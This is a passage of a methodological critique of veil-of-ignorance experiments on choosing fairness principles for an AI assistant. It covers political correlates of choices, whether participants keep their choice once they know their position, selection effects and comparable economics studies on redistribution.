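These attitudes predicted politics only after adjustment for people's background. Among the 766 people who had voted for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney in 2012, those who leaned toward the total were 6.8 percentage points less likely to have chosen Obama, the candidate more in favour of redistribution, than people of similar background in the same state. They were also 10.4 points less likely to call themselves Democrats rather than Republicans. Without this adjustment, Fisman and colleagues found no significant link with voting. Black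 and poorer Americans mostly voted for Obama, but they leaned toward the total more than others did.

The unadjusted comparison is the relevant one for the make-up of a sample, because replacing some Obama voters with Romney voters changes the mix of income, race and region as well as ideology. In this experiment, those differences largely offset one another. They might not in a left-leaning sample drawn mainly from one part of the left, such as young graduates. The youngest quarter of Fisman and colleagues' participants also leaned toward the total more than older people did, so a young sample could be more left-wing than the public without being more egalitarian.

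Participants who weighed their own payment and the other person's equally also leaned more toward a larger total than more selfish participants did. This counts against the view that impartial people favour the worst off. But the experiment had no veil, so these participants were fair by inclination, and people made impartial by a veil may choose differently.

*Building a Better America*, a much-cited 2011 survey, covered both politics and the veil. Norton and Ariely asked more than 5,500 Americans to imagine joining a country and being placed at random anywhere in its distribution of wealth, from richest to poorest. Respondents then compared unlabelled pie charts. One showed wealth in the United States, where the richest fifth owned 84%, and another showed a far more equal country. Respondents chose the more equal country 92% of the time. The figure was 90.2% among people who had voted for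 George W. Bush in 2004 and 93.5% among those who had voted for John Kerry.

Bush and Kerry voters both preferred the more equal chart, but the choice was so lopsided that it could hardly have divided them. That chart was based on incomes in Sweden, as Norton and Ariely acknowledged, and Swedish wealth is much less evenly spread than Swedish income. A Bush voter could prefer the more equal chart to the American one and still want far less redistribution than a Kerry voter.

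Norton and Ariely also asked people to design an ideal distribution by giving each fifth of the population a percentage of total wealth, and again the parties differed little. Eriksson and Simpson objected in 2012 that this question biases answers toward equality, because people start from 20% for each fifth and adjust from there. When they asked instead about the average wealth of a household in each fifth, people described much more unequal ideals. Starting everyone from the same number will also tend to hide disagreement between parties.

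The harvesting game could hide political disagreement in a similar way. Suppose people on the right would help the sparse fields as long as the group lost fewer than 2 trees for each tree those fields gained, and people on the left as long as it lost fewer than 4. An experiment with a loss of 1 tree would show no political difference, but one with a loss of 3 would show a very large difference.

### A game without the usual arguments

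People on the left and right often argue about whether the rich deserve what they have and whether the government should take it from them. Neither question comes up in the harvesting game, where luck decides which field each player gets and nobody pays tax.

Both omissions probably matter. Fisman and colleagues cite research by Kuziemko and colleagues in which much of the difference between Democrats and Republicans disappeared when questions about inequality didn't mention the government. They also report that more liberal students supported higher tax rates in the redistribution experiment by Durante and colleagues, which was also a game but had participants vote on a tax.

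As for desert, Schokkaert and Tarroux's review found that people care a great deal about where income differences come from. *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2020) shows how much this varies between countries. About 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians acted as outside judges and decided whether to redistribute earnings between two real workers. For some pairs, a lottery had decided who earned the money, and for others it went to the more productive worker. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians. About 35% of the Norwegians and about 15% of the Americans were classed as egalitarians, who would equalize earnings even when one worker had produced more. In a version where redistribution shrank the total, the loss had little effect on the judges' decisions in either country.

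This is a reason not to assume that a British percentage holds in other countries. But Weidinger and colleagues point out that earlier veil experiments gave fairly stable results across cultures, citing work in Sweden, India, South Korea, Poland and the United States. The results may look stable partly because of how researchers count them, since Frohlich and Oppenheimer's Polish and North American groups mostly chose the same principle but set very different floors.

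### Does the veil help political opponents agree?

Weidinger and colleagues suggest that the veil may be "a mechanism to reach agreement even between people with different political beliefs". Google DeepMind (2023) likewise calls it "a method of finding consensus" in its announcement.

The low R² values only weakly support this. If 72% of the left and 72% of the right choose the prioritarian principle, politics explains none of the variation in choices, but two people picked at random would still disagree about 40% of the time. The veil would then have produced disagreement that doesn't follow party lines, rather than consensus. That has some value, since a citizens' panel may find it easier to settle a question that hasn't become a party issue.

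The values also come only from people behind the veil. To show that the veil *brings* left and right together, a study must show that they disagree more without it. If politics predicts choices just as poorly among people who know their field, the veil has removed a conflict between people with good fields and people with bad ones that had nothing to do with politics. Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for age in their ventilator experiments and found that young and old disagreed sharply without the veil exercise but hardly at all after it.

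The veil may have less effect when the divide is political. Age gave people in those experiments a personal stake, and a veil works by removing personal stakes. Political disagreement comes partly from people's interests, but also from their views about what is fair, which an experimental veil doesn't hide from them.

Anyone with the public data could check whether the veil narrows the gap between the more left-wing and more right-wing halves of participants. Pooling all five studies would give a margin of error of about 8 points on the change in that gap, small enough to detect the closing of a wide one. If the two halves don't differ even without the veil, researchers would need a case that does divide left and right, such as an AI that helps unemployed people before the taxpayers who fund it.

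## Do people keep to their choice once they know their position?

A rule for a public AI system has to keep people's support after they vote and find out whether it helps them. If most supporters of the prioritarian principle drop it as soon as they learn that they are well off, the majority formed behind the veil won't last. Weidinger and colleagues tested this by having participants choose a principle a second time at the end of each session. They think stable preferences matter partly because an AI built on them needs updating less often. They also give more moral authority to preferences that people keep on reflection.

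### Who had a reason to switch?

Many repeated choices prove little. Someone who chose the prioritarian principle, had a sparse field and then draws another sparse field will get help by choosing it again. Weidinger and colleagues therefore concentrated on participants with a motive to change, who qualified in one of two ways:

- They had chosen the prioritarian principle with a sparse field, and now drew a dense one.
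- They had chosen the maximization principle with a dense field, and now drew a sparse one.

In study 2, the participants who qualified were 96 who had been behind the veil and 166 who had known their position. The table compares the two groups' odds of reflective endorsement, meaning repeating the choice.

| Study | Odds ratio for repeating the choice | 95% confidence interval | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
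| 1 | 8.6 | 2.3 to 34.0 | .005 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.9 to 7.7 | < .001 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.1 to 10.5 | .036 |
| 4 (partners known to be bots) | no significant difference | – | .21 |
| 5 (neutral labels) | no significant difference | – | .10 |

Weidinger and colleagues suggest that participants in study 4 didn't feel committed enough to stick to their choice because they knew they were playing with bots. They may be right, but the small studies test for a change of choice very weakly. In study 1, only 27 veiled participants had a motive to change. The width of that study's confidence interval suggests that a study of its size reaches significance only if the odds ratio is about 3.8 or more, so small studies like 4 and 5 could easily have missed an effect as large as those in studies 2 and 3.

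Study 3 has a different problem. Its test left out the 421 people whose harvests were out of line with their fields. The researchers had a sensible reason, since a slow player with a dense field might feel like the most disadvantaged member of the group yet get no help under the prioritarian principle. But how much people harvested depended on what they did after choosing a principle, and their choice may have affected how hard they tried. Leaving people out on this basis could make the two groups no longer comparable. It would help to see the result with everyone included.

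Study 2 had no such exclusions and was large enough to look at the two principles separately.

| First choice | New field | Repeated it, veiled | Repeated it, known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian | Dense | 66% | 30% |
| Maximization | Sparse | 29% | 33% |

Most people who chose behind the veil to help the worst off kept to that choice once they knew their position, while most who chose the largest total abandoned it. The veil's effect on whether people repeated their choice differed significantly between the two principles (*P* = .002), so the veil does not make people's choices more stable in general.

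### Three kinds of people

Random assignment made the two conditions alike at the start. But this test includes only people who made a particular first choice, and the veil changed those choices. The 66% and the 30% could therefore differ because they describe different kinds of people, even if the veil changed nobody's mind.

Suppose that everyone belongs to one of three fixed types. Committed prioritarians always choose to help the worst off, and committed maximizers always choose the largest total. Self-interested people choose whichever principle helps them when they know their field. Behind the veil they still have to choose one of the two, but they abandon it if they then learn that it doesn't benefit them.

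Write *p*, *m* and *s* for the shares of the three types. In the known-position condition, the people who choose the prioritarian principle with a sparse field are the committed prioritarians and the self-interested. When they move to a dense field, only the committed ones repeat their choice. The same reasoning applies to maximizers who move from a dense field to a sparse one, so

*p* / (*p* + *s*) = 0.30

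*m* / (*m* + *s*) = 0.33

*p* + *m* + *s* = 1

The solution is 22.3% committed prioritarians, 25.6% committed maximizers and 52.1% self-interested.

If the same people choose behind the veil, a share *v* of them will choose the prioritarian principle. This group includes all the committed prioritarians, so a fraction *p*/*v* of it will repeat the choice when it no longer helps them. Among those who choose the maximization principle, the corresponding fraction is *m*/(1 − *v*). The article doesn't report *v*, so the table shows results for three possible values.

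| Veiled share choosing the prioritarian principle | Predicted to repeat the prioritarian choice | Predicted to repeat the maximization choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 51% |
| 60% | 37% | 64% |
| 72% | 31% | 92% |
| **Observed in study 2** | **66%** | **29%** |

The predictions go in the opposite direction from the results. If nobody's underlying preferences changed, a prioritarian majority behind the veil would include many self-interested people who abandon that choice once they draw a dense field, while most of the few maximizers would be committed to theirs. The "almost 0.75" in Gabriel and McKee's chart, which probably describes study 1, would make the mismatch worse. It is also about the highest prioritarian share possible with the three types, because a quarter of people would choose maximization regardless.

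No other value of *v* makes the explanation fit both repeat rates. The prioritarian principle would have a 66% repeat rate only if 34% of veiled participants chose it at first. Maximization would have a 29% repeat rate only if 12% chose the prioritarian principle at first, which is impossible because the committed prioritarians alone make up more than 12%. People aren't really fixed types, and the percentages come from small groups. If 60% is right, the 66% is based on about 58 people and has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. But the gap between prediction and result is much larger than that, so something other than selection must have contributed.

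### The comparison should start from 2

Selection does more damage to the odds ratios for the two principles combined. Take 400 people of these three types in each condition. On average, 100 of them will move from a sparse field to a dense one and 100 from a dense field to a sparse one. With *v* at 60%, the numbers who have a motive to change look like this:

| | Known position | Veiled |
|---|---|---|
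| Committed people, who repeat their choice | 48 | 48 |
| Self-interested people, who switch | 104 | 52 |
| Odds of repeating | 0.46 | 0.92 |

The odds are exactly twice as high behind the veil, whatever the value of *v*, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Self-interested people who know their field all start with the principle that helps them, so they all have something to lose when they move. Behind the veil, they choose without knowing their field, and only half of them happen to get help, so the other half are never tested.

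An odds ratio of 1 is therefore the wrong benchmark if people even roughly resemble these three types. Against a benchmark of 2, only the result of study 1 is still significant, and barely so, since its confidence interval starts at 2.3. The intervals in studies 2 and 3 start at 1.9 and 1.1.

A simpler comparison would avoid the selection problem. The software drew everyone's second field at random, so researchers could take all the participants who drew a dense field, whatever they had chosen before, and compare the share in each condition who then chose the prioritarian principle. Study 2 would have about 194 people in each group, which gives a margin of error of around 9 points. If *v* is 60%, the published figures suggest a gap of about 17 points, at least among those who had a sparse field first.

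The public data could also resolve a discrepancy in the published figures. With *v* at 60%, the four percentages from study 2 give a combined odds ratio of about 2.3, not the published 3.8. The ratio would reach 3.8 only if about nine in ten of the 96 veiled participants had first chosen the prioritarian principle. But that would leave so few maximizers that the difference between the two principles could hardly be as clear as the researchers report. The 3.8 may describe a different comparison within the statistical model, which also covered people with no motive to change. If it is correct as described, the veil made choices a good deal more stable. If the true figure is nearer 2.3, veiled participants were about as likely to stick to a principle as selection alone would predict, and differed mainly in which principle they stuck to.

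### Did explaining the first choice lock people in?

Participants had to explain their first choice immediately before making the second. Someone who has just typed that helping the worst off is fair may feel awkward choosing differently on the next screen. The second round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by repeating their first choice.

Participants in both conditions had to explain their choice, but they had different reasons to give, so the pressure to stay consistent with those reasons may have differed too. A person who knew they had a sparse field could honestly say that the prioritarian principle helped them, and switching to maximization after drawing a dense field would be consistent with that reason. A veiled participant didn't know whether the principle would help them and was more likely to mention fairness, which applies just as much after a move to a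 dense field. Gabriel and McKee report that participants who knew their position mentioned personal benefit much more often.

This could also help to explain the maximizers. Someone who knew they had a dense field might have preferred to justify a choice that benefited them by saying that it produced the most trees for the group, and then felt bound to say the same with a sparse field. A veiled maximizer had less need for an excuse and could switch to the prioritarian principle without embarrassment, since helping the worst off looks generous even when it benefits the chooser. If so, the 22.3% and 25.6% in the calculation include some people who had become committed to their principle only a few minutes earlier.

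Weidinger and colleagues found that participants who chose behind the veil and later had a motive to change were more likely to repeat their choice if they had mentioned fairness. The odds were 7.6 times as high in study 1, 4.8 times in study 2 (95% interval 2.1 to 11.8) and 3.3 times in study 3. The researchers conclude that thinking about fairness leads to more stable choices, but pressure to be consistent could also explain the result.

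The principle people chose may also explain part of the link, since prioritarians mention fairness more often and repeat their choice more often than maximizers. Suppose again that 75% of prioritarians and 5% of maximizers mention fairness. With *v* at 60% and the repeat rates from study 2, people who mention fairness would have about 2.8 times the odds of repeating their choice, even if mentioning it had no effect on anyone's choice. That ratio is within study 2's interval but well below its estimate.

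The 66% counts against the explanation that the majority chose the prioritarian principle purely as insurance. People with that motive had no reason to keep it once they knew they had a dense field, so they should have switched. Many participants behind the veil either had another motive or acquired one when they had to explain themselves.

Researchers could find out by asking half the participants to explain their choice only after the second round. Paying people according to the second choice would show how many would give up money for the principle. Waiting a week between the two choices would help too, because people would be less likely to remember exactly what they wrote.

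### When the later choice costs money

Experiments outside AI have asked the same people for an impartial judgment and then for a decision involving real money. *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* (Czarnik, 2006) describes one with 72 students in Kraków, who were going to earn money by decoding one, two or four sheets of an encrypted medieval chronicle. Before they knew how many sheets they would get, they said how they would divide 105 złoty among three people who had decoded one, two and four sheets. Most (58%) wanted to pay in proportion to the work, giving them 15, 30 and 60 złoty.

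The students then did the decoding, earned 15 złoty a sheet, and were later paired with someone who had earned a different amount. In each round, both members of a pair voted for a tax rate between 0 and 100%. The computer averaged the two votes, took that share of both incomes, deducted 10% or 30% of the revenue as a cost, and split the rest equally. Each student's final pay was their average over all the rounds. With earnings of 60 and 15 złoty and the lower cost, a 50% tax left the richer student about 13 złoty worse off and the poorer one about 9 złoty better off.

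Czarnik checked whether the poorer students kept to their own idea of fair pay. In 29 of the first 35 games, the pair had earned enough for both to receive what the poorer student had called fair. Yet in 23 of those 29 games (79%), the poorer student's decisions would have pushed the richer one below that amount. Some transfers also lost most of the money taken. In pairs with 30 and 15 złoty and the higher cost, a 50% tax took 7.13 złoty from the richer student and gave the poorer one 0.38. The poorer students in these pairs still voted for an average rate of 41%.

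In the harvesting game, about 71% of veiled participants who had chosen maximization dropped it after drawing a sparse field, where it no longer helped them. This partly matches the other experiment, where people also readily abandoned a rule that left them at the bottom.

A prioritarian rule depends on high earners keeping to it, however, and the Kraków experiment provides little evidence on whether they would. High earners voted for average tax rates of only 1% to 5%, but they could do so without breaking their own rule, since most students had endorsed pay in proportion to work, which didn't require high earners to give anything away. The first judgment was also unpaid and concerned three imaginary people, so students might not have seen it as a promise about their own conduct. And poorer students who repeatedly saw a partner vote for no tax may have voted for a high tax in response.

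The same experiment gives another reason for caution about repeated choices. Poorer students who first played against someone four times as rich later voted for high taxes against someone only twice as rich. Those who met the partners in the opposite order voted for lower taxes against the richest. Czarnik suggests this was inertia, meaning that people keep behaving the same way in a new situation after the reason for it has gone. Participants in the AI assistance studies may also have repeated a principle partly out of habit.

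Researchers need separate groups to see how people choose when they have no earlier veiled choice to live up to. Bjerk (*In Front of and Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, 2016) paid participants for completing tasks and had each of them propose a level of redistribution only once, either before or after learning everyone's earnings. He chose this design because Durante and colleagues had asked the same people at both stages, and their earlier choice could have influenced the later one.

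Before participants knew the earnings, more than 85% proposed some redistribution, usually a modest amount, and fewer than 10% proposed splitting everything equally. Among those who knew the earnings, about 70% proposed either no redistribution or an equal split. Most people in the top half proposed no redistribution, and most in the bottom half proposed an equal split. Bjerk concluded that most support for redistribution behind the veil was insurance against low earnings.

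People who have never been behind a veil are thus mostly self-interested when money is at stake, much like the known-position participants in study 2. For a citizens' panel, the important question is whether time behind the veil would make well-paid people more generous afterwards. Bjerk's design can't answer it because nobody chose twice. He did find that when participants could exchange anonymous messages after learning their earnings, many more of the top half of earners proposed a high level of redistribution. A panel that wants its rule to last may therefore need to keep its members talking after they find out who gains.

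### Changing the principle to fit the choice

People can also change their principles to match their conduct. Rustichini and Villeval (2014), in *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences*, asked people which divisions of money were fair in three games, including the dictator game. A week later, the same people played the games for real money and then judged the divisions again. Rustichini and Villeval write that people adjust their principles to fit their actions as much as the reverse. Those who revised their judgments had behaved more selfishly, and they did so only in games where their choices had no strategic consequences.

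The harvesting game has no strategic consequences either, since the other players can't respond. A participant who switched to maximization after drawing a dense field might have thought they were now acting selfishly, or might have persuaded themselves that the largest total had been the better rule all along. Weidinger and colleagues recorded only the choice, so their data can't distinguish these explanations. The difference could matter for a public rule, because people who feel guilty about opposing a rule may still accept that it is just, while people who have convinced themselves that another rule is better may campaign to repeal it.

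### How this differs from reflective equilibrium

Weidinger and colleagues present their test as a version of what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares general principles with their judgments about particular cases. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* explains that when the two conflict, the person either rejects the principle or reconsiders the judgment, and continues until they fit together. Rawls rejected utilitarianism because its practical consequences clashed with his moral intuitions.

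Revision is therefore part of the method. Suppose a participant votes for maximization, draws a sparse field, sees how little its owner harvests and decides that the principle is unfair. She has tested a principle against a case and changed her mind for a reason, which is what Rawls asks of people. Under the harvesting test, she counts as failing to endorse her choice on reflection, while a participant who clicked the same button again without thinking would count as endorsing his. Some of the 71% who abandoned maximization may have been reflecting like her, though a sparse field also gave them a selfish reason to switch.

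The test checks whether people can accept a principle after they learn how it treats them, which is one of the things Rawls cared about, but only for one case, in one game, a few minutes after the first choice. A closer test would take participants through several cases in which their principle gives an uncomfortable answer, such as an AI that spends nearly all its time on one very sparse field for a handful of trees. At each step they could keep the principle, amend it or accept the uncomfortable answer, and say why. Someone who started with the prioritarian principle and later added a limit on how much the group should give up would have changed their answer, but would probably be closer to reflective equilibrium.
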